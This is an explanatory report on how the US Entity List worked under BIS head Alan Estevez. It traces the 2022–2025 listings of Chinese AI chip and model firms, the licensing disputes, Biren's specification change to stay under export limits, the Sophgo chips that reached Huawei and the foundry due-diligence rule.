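# Alan Estevez and the Entity List: US listings of Chinese AI chip and computing firms, 2022 to 2025

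## How the Entity List works and how Estevez said firms get on it

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. Exports to those on the list need a licence that would not otherwise be required. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls US exports of commercial and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), publishes and enforces the list. Between 2022 and January 2025, the US government added the Chinese AI chip designers Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and Sophgo, and Zhipu, which develops AI models. It also tightened the terms for Chinese supercomputing organisations already on the list.

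Alan Estevez headed BIS under President Biden, as Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security. He came from the Defense Department, where, in a career of more than 36 years, he had been chief logistician and the second most senior official for buying weapons. In July 2022, as head of BIS, he told both houses of Congress that he was reviewing export policy towards China. That October he spoke at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said he was not an export control lawyer, and that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had wanted him partly because he looked at exports from a national security perspective. The transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), includes his short and rather loose account of how firms get on the list.

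A committee of several departments makes each listing, so "Estevez's listings" can only mean those made while he ran BIS.

### The legal test and the vote

BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might pass goods on to weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). The change that matters for chip firms came in August 2008, when BIS (2008) opened the list to organisations whose activities run against US national security or foreign policy interests in general.

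The current regulation, BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, requires the government to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has been involved in such activities, is involved in them, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Officials must be able to state their facts, but those facts need only support a reasonable belief, which can be about a risk of future involvement. The government can therefore list an organisation that has not broken US export rules or even handled American goods.

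The regulation gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the armed forces of states that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism;
- making, servicing or supplying conventional weapons against US interests;
- obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials verify where exported goods went and what the buyer does with them;
- conduct that creates a risk of export violations.

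None of these mentions advanced computing, so US officials who want to list a chip designer have to rely on the general wording or argue that the firm's products help to build weapons. A firm can also be listed solely because its government keeps blocking end-use checks. Estevez told the CNAS audience that under a new rule this could happen after 60 days.

The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the list. Its members are the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member department can propose a listing, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding an organisation takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to a more senior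 interdepartmental committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President.

Commerce chairs the committee, but the other departments can outvote it on an addition. Any single department can block a removal, at least until someone appeals, so a firm gets on the list far more easily than it gets off. A listed firm may ask the committee in writing to remove it, but if the committee refuses, the firm cannot appeal further within the agency.

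Appeals seem to be rare. At a hearing on 28 February 2023, published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023), Estevez said that 1.1% of licence and listing discussions rise even to assistant secretaries. Representative Brian Mast suspected that the State Department's leaders were holding back approved listings to avoid angering Beijing. Estevez said he knew of no listing that the interagency committee had passed and BIS had not published. Daniel Kritenbrink, an assistant secretary of state, added that before voting the departments consider whether a listing might inadvertently harm American or allied interests. If the departments do drop a listing for diplomatic reasons, they probably do so at that stage, which the public cannot see.

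### What a listing requires, and what footnote 4 adds

Each entry on the list contains a licence requirement, which defines the goods it covers, and a licence review policy, which is the standard officials apply to applications. The legal duty falls on the seller, who needs a BIS licence to export the covered goods, re-export them from a third country, or transfer them within a country if the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the final recipient or the end user. Most of the exceptions that let exporters skip a licence in other trade are unavailable. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the applications together.

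According to BIS, the most common review policy is a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse the licence unless the applicant shows a reason to grant it. Other entries are less strict, prescribing case-by-case review or covering only some of the goods that BIS regulates.

A listing applies only to goods covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on commercial and dual-use exports. It does not freeze a firm's money, stop Americans from buying its products or ban all dealings with it, though BIS advises companies to treat any dealing with a listed firm as a warning sign.

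This leaves a large gap for chip designers, which usually own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan that manufactures chips for others. The finished chips can go from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. A foreign direct product rule closes the gap by bringing goods made abroad under US control if their makers used specified US technology, software or equipment. Estevez told the CNAS audience that, as a result, a Chinese firm that had expected TSMC to make its high-end chip could no longer have it made there and sold back to it. He was describing the October 2022 chip controls, which restrict advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China, whoever the buyer is.

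Footnote 4, a mark on some entries in the list, similarly applies a foreign direct product rule to individual organisations. Under BIS's regulation, a seller anywhere in the world then needs a US licence for the foreign-made goods that the rule covers, and the organisation's entry includes the licence review policy for those goods. Other numbered footnotes apply different versions of the rule to other groups of listed firms.

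The more American equipment a foundry could replace, the more easily it could avoid the rule. Estevez said that about eleven of the chipmaking tools BIS had just restricted came only from US makers. He wanted to use foreign direct product rules, which apply to businesses in allied countries, sparingly, and said he would not need them where an ally adopted similar controls.

### Estevez's criteria

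Estevez said at CNAS that officials needed more evidence than a news article before they listed anyone, though a report could start an inquiry. He said that "if there's enough smoke, we figure there's fire", and that the staff then dug until they found it. Taken literally, this means officials assumed the answer before they investigated. He spoke more carefully to Congress four months later, when he was under more pressure.

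Representative Young Kim asked Estevez why CRRC, a Chinese company she called a well-known supplier to the Chinese military, was on a Defense Department list of military companies but not on the Entity List. Estevez answered that the Defense Department list had no consequences for the companies on it, whereas he needed data, "as opposed to research", to put a company on the Entity List. Kim replied that lawyers the committee had consulted saw little legal risk. She said Congress had set a low bar for listings and exempted BIS from the usual law on administrative procedure, and BIS had won both of the recent lawsuits that her staff could find. Estevez said his own lawyers regularly told him why he could not list someone.

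Kim was right about the wording of the regulation, since a significant risk of future involvement is enough to list a firm. Estevez was describing a practice stricter than the text, so a Chinese firm's absence from the list in these years is weak evidence that US officials had no worries about it.

Kim also charged that BIS had slowed down, counting 114 Chinese listings in 2019, 147 in 2020, 85 in 2021 and 68 in 2022. Estevez denied any decline. He cited 160 Chinese additions since the administration began, which is close to Kim's total of 153 for 2021 and 2022.

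In his earlier answer about CRRC, Estevez said he liked to see that a company actually received exports covered by US rules, a condition he did not mention at CNAS. Otherwise, listing it was "a useless enterprise", although BIS did list some firms that received very few such exports. On evidence for listings, he told the CNAS audience that BIS had analysts with the highest security clearances and could give tasks to the intelligence agencies. Much of the case against a given firm is therefore presumably secret, and outsiders can judge it only by the sentence or two that BIS publishes with the listing.

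Estevez said BIS acted for national security and foreign policy, and had no plan for the "economic destruction of China". He did not balance trade against security, and he did not consult his counterpart for trade in the Commerce Department when preparing a measure. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, suggested that the October 2022 controls might do more damage to China's economy than to its military, and asked whether that counted. Estevez said it could be a consideration, but national security would take priority. He added that the controls covered only the most advanced chips, and that he had no objection to China making chips for airbags.

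That answer does little to settle the dispute about motive. Someone who gives security absolute priority will accept any amount of economic harm as a side effect, and it is hard for Beijing to tell harm on that scale from intended harm. Estevez's denial is more persuasive for the measures he did not take, such as controls on older chips, than for those he took.

He did accept one limit, which was that a measure had to be effective. If he stopped an American firm from shipping something "ubiquitous in the world", the buyer would get it elsewhere and the threat would remain. By this standard, listing a chip designer is more likely to work with footnote 4, because few foundries can make advanced chips, than if the listing only stops the sale of ordinary computer parts.

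Estevez also said at the February hearing that the country-wide controls barred advanced chips for every buyer in China because the government could not tell whether a chip would run a gaming system or a military AI program. Officials separately checked individual companies to see whether they were helping the Chinese military. A listing therefore targeted a particular firm's conduct, and it could restrict goods that the general rules did not cover.

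### The dispute over licences for listed firms

"We all like to say blacklist," Estevez told the CNAS audience, "but it's really not a blacklist." He called the list a regulatory tool that could turn into a blacklist for some companies. His example was a listed chipmaker whose entry blocked only the most advanced manufacturing tools, so BIS could still license the sale of a less advanced one. His description is legally accurate, but because the usual policy is a presumption of denial, "blacklist" fits many entries better in practice than he implied.

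Estevez's critics in Congress thought the Entity List should work much more like a blacklist. At the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, chairman Michael McCaul confronted him with licensing data for Chinese companies on the list. BIS had approved more than $23 billion worth of applications and denied 8%, figures that McCaul said covered January to March 2022. He also cited $60 billion in licences for sales to Huawei, the telecommunications company, and $40 billion for SMIC, the chip manufacturer, over a six-month period.

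Estevez replied that the list "is not a blanket embargo" and that each entry had its own licensing rule. The rule for Huawei, which the Trump administration had written, allowed goods below the level of 5G networks and cloud computing. SMIC's entry blocked what the company would need to make the most advanced chips but left room for other goods, and SMIC had also been subject to the country-wide controls since October 2022. Estevez said all of this was under assessment. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, defended the numbers with a different argument. He said that companies generally do not apply for a licence when they know the government will refuse, so approvals will always outnumber denials. He added that licensing also shows the government what American firms are selling to listed companies.

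The dispute is partly about how approval rates are calculated. Estevez had said at CNAS that the true approval rate for China was about 67%, not the 95% he kept hearing, because the higher figure left out applications that BIS returns with questions and that are never resubmitted. If BIS receives 100 applications, approves 70, denies 6 and returns 24, it has approved 70% of those submitted and 92% of those decided, and both rates are correct. McCaul's 8% is the share of applications denied, and it does not imply that BIS approved the other 92%. The dollar total may also exceed the value of actual exports, since an exporter can ship less than a licence allows, or nothing at all.

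Stephen Coonen, who had been the Defense Department's lead adviser on technology exports to China and had resigned in protest, attacked Meeks's argument five months later. In *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies*, Coonen (2023) agreed that nobody applies for a hopeless licence. But he argued that firms push the boundary a little at a time rather than holding back out of caution, and that each approval becomes a precedent for the next. He reported that companies had told Defense officials that if they should not export something, the government could deny it. The approval rate he cites, over 91%, covers all licensed technology for China, so it bears on listed firms only indirectly. Exporters could push the boundary in the same way on sales to listed firms, though this would work least well where the review policy is a presumption of denial.

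Data on individual licences could show whether the $23 billion went on commonplace parts or on equipment that mattered, but the committee authorised the release of aggregate figures only, without applicants' names or descriptions of the goods. McCaul's numbers therefore show that a great deal of trade with listed firms was still permitted, but not whether that trade was dangerous.

Coonen's second complaint applies even to entries with the harshest terms. He called the list useless against diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes goods on to a restricted one. Chinese firms change their names and addresses or set up new companies, while American officials have only 180 days after a shipment to request a check in China, compared with five years elsewhere. He also objected that the government acts only after it has found wrongdoing. The legal test does not require officials to wait, so this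 objection is to how they use it. In February 2023 Estevez conceded part of the complaint about diversion, saying that there was "a bit of whack-a-mole" and that when a company put up a facade, BIS would list the facade as well.

Coonen proposed listing a whole corporate group whenever any part of it diverted goods or had ties to the Chinese military. In Estevez's time, a listing did not automatically extend to separately incorporated subsidiaries, so the committee had to name each one. In September 2025, after he had left, BIS issued a rule that automatically extended listings to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. That November, it suspended the rule for one year (BIS, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

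## The listings of 2022 and 2023: supercomputing centres, Cambricon, Inspur, Biren and Moore Threads

In October 2022, BIS under Estevez only changed the terms for Chinese computing organisations already on the Entity List. It added new ones in December 2022, March 2023 and October 2023.

### October 2022: footnote 4 for 28 organisations

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced that it was applying footnote 4 to 28 Chinese organisations. The change was part of *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that also contained the country-wide chip controls, and it took effect two weeks later. The US government had listed all 28 organisations between 2015 and 2021, before Estevez took over.

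The US government added the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List in February 2015. The university had used American processors and boards to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers at these centres, and US officials believed the machines served "nuclear explosive activities". The government added five more organisations in June 2019 for their work on exascale computers (machines that can do a billion billion calculations a second) and their military ties. In April 2021, it added seven for supporting China's armed forces or weapons programmes, including the chip developer Phytium and the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.

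Several of the remaining twelve are known for different work. Dahua makes surveillance cameras, SenseTime and Megvii develop facial recognition, and iFlytek develops speech recognition. Estevez was therefore speaking loosely when he told the CNAS audience that the 28 were firms "engaged in supercomputer development". BIS's written explanation was broader, covering the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles as well as the use of AI to track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

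All 28 entities already needed a licence for everything subject to the EAR, so footnote 4 extended the requirement to goods made abroad. BIS explained that foreign factories make many supercomputer parts with US technology, so ordinary controls would do little to limit the American contribution. Changing an entry requires a unanimous vote of the End-User Review Committee, so every department on it must have agreed.

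The same rule required a licence for specified chips and computer parts going into any supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) in high-precision arithmetic, or twice that at lower precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. Footnote 4 has no such threshold. For the 28 organisations, it also covers parts for smaller machines and for work unrelated to supercomputers.

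Beijing said little at first, a response that Ellen Nakashima of The Washington Post called "remarkably muted" at the CNAS event. Estevez pointed out that the Communist Party had gone into its congress right after the announcement. He hoped any Chinese response would take into account that the controls were targeted.

### December 2022: Cambricon

The next round took effect on 16 December 2022 and added 36 organisations. According to the press release *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), BIS listed 30 for supporting China's military modernisation, four because they might divert goods, one over human rights abuses and one for helping Iran produce drones. Twenty-one of the 30 were "major artificial intelligence (AI) chip" developers, makers and sellers. Ten of these have Cambricon in their names. The rest include an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group and the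 Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), the official text of the rule, gives the same reason for listing all 21 entities: they had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. BIS added that they "are, or have close ties to, government organizations" that support the military and the defence industry. Cambricon is a company, so BIS presumably meant that it had close ties to such an organisation. BIS did not say which organisation, what Cambricon had bought or when.

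Suppliers need a licence to send the 21 anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, and the 21 entries carry footnote 4. No other organisation added that day received it. BIS listed Yangtze Memory, for example, because it might pass goods to Huawei or the camera maker Hikvision, and applied the same presumption of denial without the footnote. BIS probably omitted the footnote because Yangtze Memory makes its own memory chips and mainly needs foreign machines, whereas a chip designer needs a foundry.

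Estevez said that BIS was building on its October actions by restricting China's ability to use AI and other "powerful, commercially available technologies" for military modernisation and human rights abuses. He did not mention Cambricon, but his reference to commercially available technologies suggests that a chip could concern him even if it was not designed for military use.

On the same day, BIS announced that it was removing a net 25 Chinese organisations from its restricted lists. They had been on the Unverified List, which names foreign organisations that US officials have been unable to check. The Chinese government had cooperated with the end-use checks that cleared them. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS, credited the new policy under which organisations could be added to the Entity List if checks on them were blocked.

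### March 2023: Inspur

BIS listed the server maker Inspur on 2 March 2023, two days after the hearing at which Representative Kim accused the bureau of slowing down. The rule, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), added 37 organisations in several countries. Six received a footnote 4 designation and a presumption of denial for licence applications: Inspur Group, the processor designer Loongson, the AI software company 4Paradigm and three research organisations.

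BIS gave its official reason in one sentence, writing that the six had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. It did not repeat the December claim about ties to government organisations.

BIS gave more detail about two other companies in the same rule, both called Suzhou Centec. It wrote that they had sought American goods for People's Liberation Army programmes and had supplied customers on the Entity List, and that one of them advertised military uses for its products. BIS gave no such detail about Inspur, perhaps because the evidence was more sensitive or thinner. Two years later it was more specific, listing six Inspur subsidiaries for contributing to supercomputers for military use (BIS 2025).

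In BIS's press release *Commerce Adds 37 to Entity List* (2023), Estevez was commenting on the whole batch, which included suppliers to Russia and to Burma's military regime. He said the United States would not allow "diversion of peaceful trade" that weakened its security. Inspur does fit his earlier remark that he liked to see a company actually receiving goods covered by US rules, since a server maker has to buy many processors.

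### October 2023: Biren and Moore Threads

On 17 October 2023, BIS listed 13 organisations belonging to Biren and Moore Threads, which both design graphics processors that can run AI models. Seven have Biren in their names and three have Moore Thread, and the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) described the whole group as two chip companies and their affiliates. Suppliers need a licence to send any of the 13 items subject to the EAR, applications face a presumption of denial, and footnote 4 applies to the whole group. BIS set the same terms for Cambricon but gave a very different reason.

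BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) states that the companies develop advanced computing chips, that such chips can provide AI capabilities that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that "this activity" is contrary to US interests. The activity in question is chip design itself. BIS did not accuse the companies of acquiring American goods for the military, and it named no military customer or partner. Nor did it write that they posed a significant risk of becoming involved in something harmful, as it had for Yangtze Memory.

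The stated reasons for listing Cambricon and Inspur match Estevez's criteria because they concern conduct and involve American goods, but outsiders cannot check whether the evidence met the standard he set. The published facts about Biren and Moore Threads are easy to check, since nobody disputes that the companies design advanced chips, but they show only what the companies make.

In February 2023, Estevez distinguished country-wide controls, which rest on what a chip could be used for, from listings, which rest on a company's conduct. The reason BIS published in October 2023 for listing Biren and Moore Threads weakens that distinction, because it rests on what their chips could be used for. The same reason would apply to any Chinese firm that designs advanced AI chips, and BIS did not explain why it chose these two.

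There is a reasonable case for listing a chip designer based on what its chips can do. Once the designer has sold its chips to a data centre, American officials can hardly find out what runs on them. In the October 2022 rule, BIS had also referred to a "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips being diverted to support military modernisation. Biren had barely started selling. Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue of 499,000 yuan in 2022 and 62 million yuan in 2023. If officials had waited for proof of a military customer, they might have acted only after the chips were in use.

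Officials may also have had secret evidence about the two companies. But BIS disclosed almost nothing in its sentence about Cambricon's ties, and it could have written a similar one about these companies without exposing a source. Either it had no comparable evidence, or it thought it no longer needed any.

### TSMC's halt in 2022 and the altered BR100

Biren had run into trouble with US rules a year before its listing. The country-wide controls of October 2022 applied to a chip only if it exceeded both of two limits. The first, as SemiAnalysis explains in *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) to and from other chips, not counting ordinary memory. The second was a computing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that did 600 trillion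 operations a second on 8-bit numbers would score 4,800.

Biren's best chip, the BR100, could do 2,048 trillion such operations, which gives a score of 16,384. Biren and BIS counted operations differently, but the chip was so far over the limit that this probably made no difference. Its transfer rate was much closer to the limit. Eight of Biren's own links carried 64 GB/s each and a standard connection carried another 128 GB/s, for a total of 640 GB/s. Removing one link cut the total to 576 GB/s, which put the chip under the transfer limit and let it escape the controls without losing computing speed.

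Biren changed the specification in this way. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), which summarises a Financial Times report, gives the same two figures, 640 and 576. An unnamed senior engineer at Biren told the newspaper that the transfer rate could be calculated in several ways. Biren had started to redesign its chips and hoped that TSMC would make them.

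SemiAnalysis doubted that the change should count, because the US government could not verify that the eighth link was disabled. It also pointed to a much faster connection, of 896 GB/s, between the two pieces of silicon inside the BR100. The smaller BR104 used only one of these pieces, and its external connections totalled 384 GB/s, well under the limit. But its silicon still contained the fast connection, though inactive, and the rules were unclear on whether inactive parts counted. SemiAnalysis thought Chinese packaging firms could take BR104s apart and build BR100s from them.

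Reports about TSMC's response conflicted. eeNews Europe's *Chip war sees TSMC stop work on Chinese AI chip* described an earlier report that TSMC and Biren considered both chips below the threshold, so production could continue. Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) then cited an unnamed source on 25 October who said TSMC had suspended production of Biren's advanced chips, although it had not decided whether they met the threshold. SemiAnalysis called the report of continued supply false.

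The evidence that TSMC halted supply to Biren is fairly strong, though it comes mostly from anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware, in *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions*, relayed a Taiwanese report that Biren planned to lay off a third of its staff because it did not know when TSMC would supply it again. TSMC said publicly only that it complied with all relevant rules, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC suspends production of powerful GPU chip for Chinese tech firm*. Biren maintained that the restrictions did not cover its chips. The Commerce Department would not comment on individual companies but said it expected all of them to comply.

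Biren's advertising may have made matters worse. Bloomberg's source linked the halt to public information that Biren's products outperformed Nvidia's A100, a chip the new rules barred from China. Jon Peddie Research's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* notes that on 9 September 2022, a month before the rules came out, Biren announced that even its slower BR104 beat the A100 in a standard benchmark. To restart production, Biren had to show that its chips were below the limits or obtain a US licence.

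### What the Biren listing added

Suppose Biren orders a modest chip from TSMC, which makes it in Taiwan with American equipment. The chip has a computing score of 1,000 and a transfer rate of 200 GB/s.

Before 17 October 2023, TSMC could send the chip to Biren without a US licence. The foreign direct product rule in the country-wide controls applied only if the maker had used specified US technology or equipment and the chip exceeded the performance limits. This chip met only the first condition. TSMC would still have needed a licence if it knew the chip was going into a Chinese supercomputer or to an organisation with a footnote 4 designation on the Entity List, but Biren was not yet on the list.

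From 17 October 2023, TSMC needs a licence for the same chip, and BIS will presumably refuse it. Footnote 4 keeps the condition about US technology but, instead of setting performance limits, applies if the seller knows that an organisation marked with the footnote is a party to the sale or that the chip will go into that organisation's products. The law firm Hughes Hubbard explains in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* that a foundry also needs the licence to supply anyone acting on a listed company's behalf. Biren therefore could not lawfully avoid the rule by ordering through a trading company, although concealment might still work if TSMC had no reason to suspect it.

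BIS allowed almost no transition period. Shipments already on their way on 17 October could continue under the old terms until 16 November, but finished chips still at the foundry needed a licence.

BIS announced revised country-wide controls on the same day as the listing, but most took effect a month later, on 17 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) notes that the 2022 versions stayed in force until then. The revised controls covered chips such as Nvidia's A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the 2022 limits. They would very probably have covered the altered BR100 too, because it relied on the same gap in those limits.

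The table shows when TSMC would have needed a US licence to supply Biren with each kind of chip.

| Period | Original BR100 | BR100 cut to 576 GB/s | Modest chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2022 to 16 October 2023 | Yes, under the country-wide controls | No, if the redesign counted | No |
| 17 October to 16 November 2023 | Yes, under both | Yes, because of the listing | Yes, because of the listing |
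| From 17 November 2023 | Yes, under both | Yes, very probably under both | Yes, because of the listing |

For Biren's fastest chips, the listing added little to the country-wide controls that were already in force or took effect a month later. Its lasting effect was on slower chips, which Biren could otherwise have kept ordering, and on everything else subject to the EAR, such as American design software and test equipment. It also removed the incentive to keep adjusting specifications to stay just under a limit.

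Footnote 4 formally applies to foundries inside China as well. It covers transfers within a country, and chips from a Chinese foundry that depends on American equipment meet its condition about US technology. But BIS has far less power to enforce the rule in China than against TSMC.

Later accounts attribute more to the 2023 listing than the dates support. The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*, for instance, says the listing caused Biren to lose TSMC as a manufacturer, although TSMC had reportedly stopped production a year earlier. It is unclear whether TSMC made anything for Biren in between. If it did not, the listing turned a precaution that TSMC could have reversed into a legal barrier that only BIS could lift.

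The direct financial damage also looks limited. Tom's Hardware, in *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO*, reports that Biren's addition to the Entity List contributed to a loss of 108.7 million yuan in 2023. That can be only part of the company's total loss for the year, which its annual report puts at 1.74 billion yuan. Biren had already lost 1.47 billion yuan in 2022, before it was listed. By 2025 it was selling newer chips, the BR106 and BR166, in volume.

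## The listings of January 2025: Sophgo and Zhipu

On 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office, BIS announced two rules that together added 27 organisations to the Entity List. One listed the chip designer Sophgo and 15 other organisations, most of them linked to it. The other listed ten companies in the group around Zhipu, which develops large language models, and one company working on chipmaking equipment. Both rules took effect the next day.

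### How a TSMC chip reached Huawei

Sophgo grew out of Bitmain, a Beijing maker of bitcoin mining machines that split off its AI chip business in 2020 (Sun, *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei*, 2024). Sophgo designed AI chips and general-purpose processors, which TSMC made. TSMC could not make chips for Huawei, which the US had listed in 2019 and put under tighter rules in 2020.

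In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC had learned on 11 October that chips it made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei, according to a Taiwanese official cited in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). It stopped shipping to that customer and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI-capable chips made with its 7-nanometre process or a more advanced one.

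TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules came in. Sophgo, by then named in reports as the customer, said on 28 October that it had never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and that it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this.

Sophgo's denial is hard to believe, although one part of the public evidence against it is weak. TechInsights established that TSMC had made the silicon, but the claim that it matched a chip Sophgo had ordered comes from two unnamed people quoted in The Japan Times (2025). If they are right, an innocent resale is unlikely, because Huawei could hardly build its processor around a part another company had designed for a different product.

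Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips of this design and that they probably went to Huawei. In October 2024, when the affair had just come to light, Sun had estimated that TSMC made only hundreds of thousands for Sophgo. The two unnamed people also said that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. For comparison, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives.

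### The Sophgo listing

Fourteen of the 16 organisations are in China and two are in Singapore. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) sets the same terms for all 16 as the earlier listings of Biren and Moore Threads, including footnote 4.

BIS's stated reason begins, like the one for Biren and Moore Threads, with the weapons and surveillance that advanced chips can support. BIS also claimed that the organisations supply Chinese public security bodies and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not say that Sophgo had already diverted anything, though officials had been looking into the matter for three months. They may not have wanted to commit themselves while the TSMC investigation was open, and the legal test requires only a significant risk.

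BIS's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), describes the 16 entities as acting "at the behest of Beijing" to help China produce its own advanced chips. The rule does not mention instructions from Beijing, and BIS offered no evidence of any.

TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo before the listing. As with Biren, the listing added a legal barrier to what had been the supplier's decision. It also covers Sophgo's less advanced products, which the November order had not restricted if they could not be used for AI.

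### The foundry rule

A listing works only if the seller knows it is dealing with a listed organisation. Huawei had been on the list for five years when TechInsights found the TSMC silicon. So on the day it listed Sophgo, BIS also changed what foundries must check, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Until then, a foundry relied largely on what the customer said about a chip's performance. BIS had published warning signs to help foundries spot suspicious chips. One was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.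 SemiAnalysis had raised a similar worry in 2022 about Biren's smaller chip. Even a foundry that packaged the chip itself might have a contract that barred it from studying the customer's design files.

The new rule reverses the starting assumption. A foundry must treat any advanced logic chip (broadly, one made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one) as a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. It can do so in three ways:

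- a designer that the US government trusts confirms that the chip is below the performance limits;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies how many transistors the finished product has;
- a packaging company approved by BIS verifies the number of transistors.

BIS chose these tests because a foundry can apply them without relying on the customer's honesty. It knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

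BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as "authorised" if they gave the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry had to pass to BIS every quarter. The foundry also had to fill in a form about each authorised designer and consider, for example, whether the final destination was a freight company or whether someone seemed to be paying too much. Companies with headquarters in China could not be approved, because BIS thought they might come under pressure to give foundries false information.

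Before the rule, TSMC could generally ship unpackaged 7-nanometre chips to a packaging company in China if the Chinese designer ordering them was not on the Entity List and said they were below the limits, and if nothing looked suspicious. Since 31 January 2025, when foundries had to start complying, TSMC has needed a licence for these shipments, because it can no longer rely on the designer's statement and no packaging company in China can verify the chips. TSMC can still supply the designer with a chip if it packages the chip in Taiwan and confirms that the transistor count is within the limit.

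This deals with part of what Estevez had called "whack-a-mole", because TSMC no longer has to work out which new customer is a front for Huawei. A front company that posed as an independent Taiwanese designer could still get through.

Estevez said BIS was "holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips are not being diverted". In 2022 he had wanted to be sparing with rules that bind companies in allied countries, but by 2025 he was giving the largest of those companies an ongoing duty to investigate its customers and report to the US government.

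In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate Biden measure of January 2025 that required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The foundry rule relied on that requirement to cover exports to countries outside the existing controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, complained in a letter published by the committee (*Moolenaar*, 2026) that foundries could no longer be sure whether the foundry rule's checks applied to chips for unapproved designers outside China. He also called Sophgo a Huawei "front company", a stronger charge than BIS had made.

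BIS evidently considered the foundry rule still in force. In April 2026, BIS (2026) gave authorised designers until the end of the year to apply for approval. That November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the measure leaves foundries fewer ways to clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

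### The Zhipu listing and its terms

Zhipu develops AI models rather than chips. BIS had already listed other AI software companies, including SenseTime and 4Paradigm, but Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models to be listed, according to *Zhipu AI* in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

In the rule (Federal Register, 2025), BIS gave one reason for listing all ten companies, that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". Seven of the companies have Zhipu in their names, and one of the other three shares a room number with a Zhipu subsidiary. *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist* (Zhang, 2025) counts all ten as Zhipu's.

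Each Zhipu entry requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR and sets a presumption of denial. Geopolitechs reports that Zhipu received footnote 4, but the table of entries in the Federal Register shows that it did not. Zhipu's entries lack the small 4 after the licence requirement and the citation of the foreign direct product rule that appear in Sophgo's entries, published the same day.

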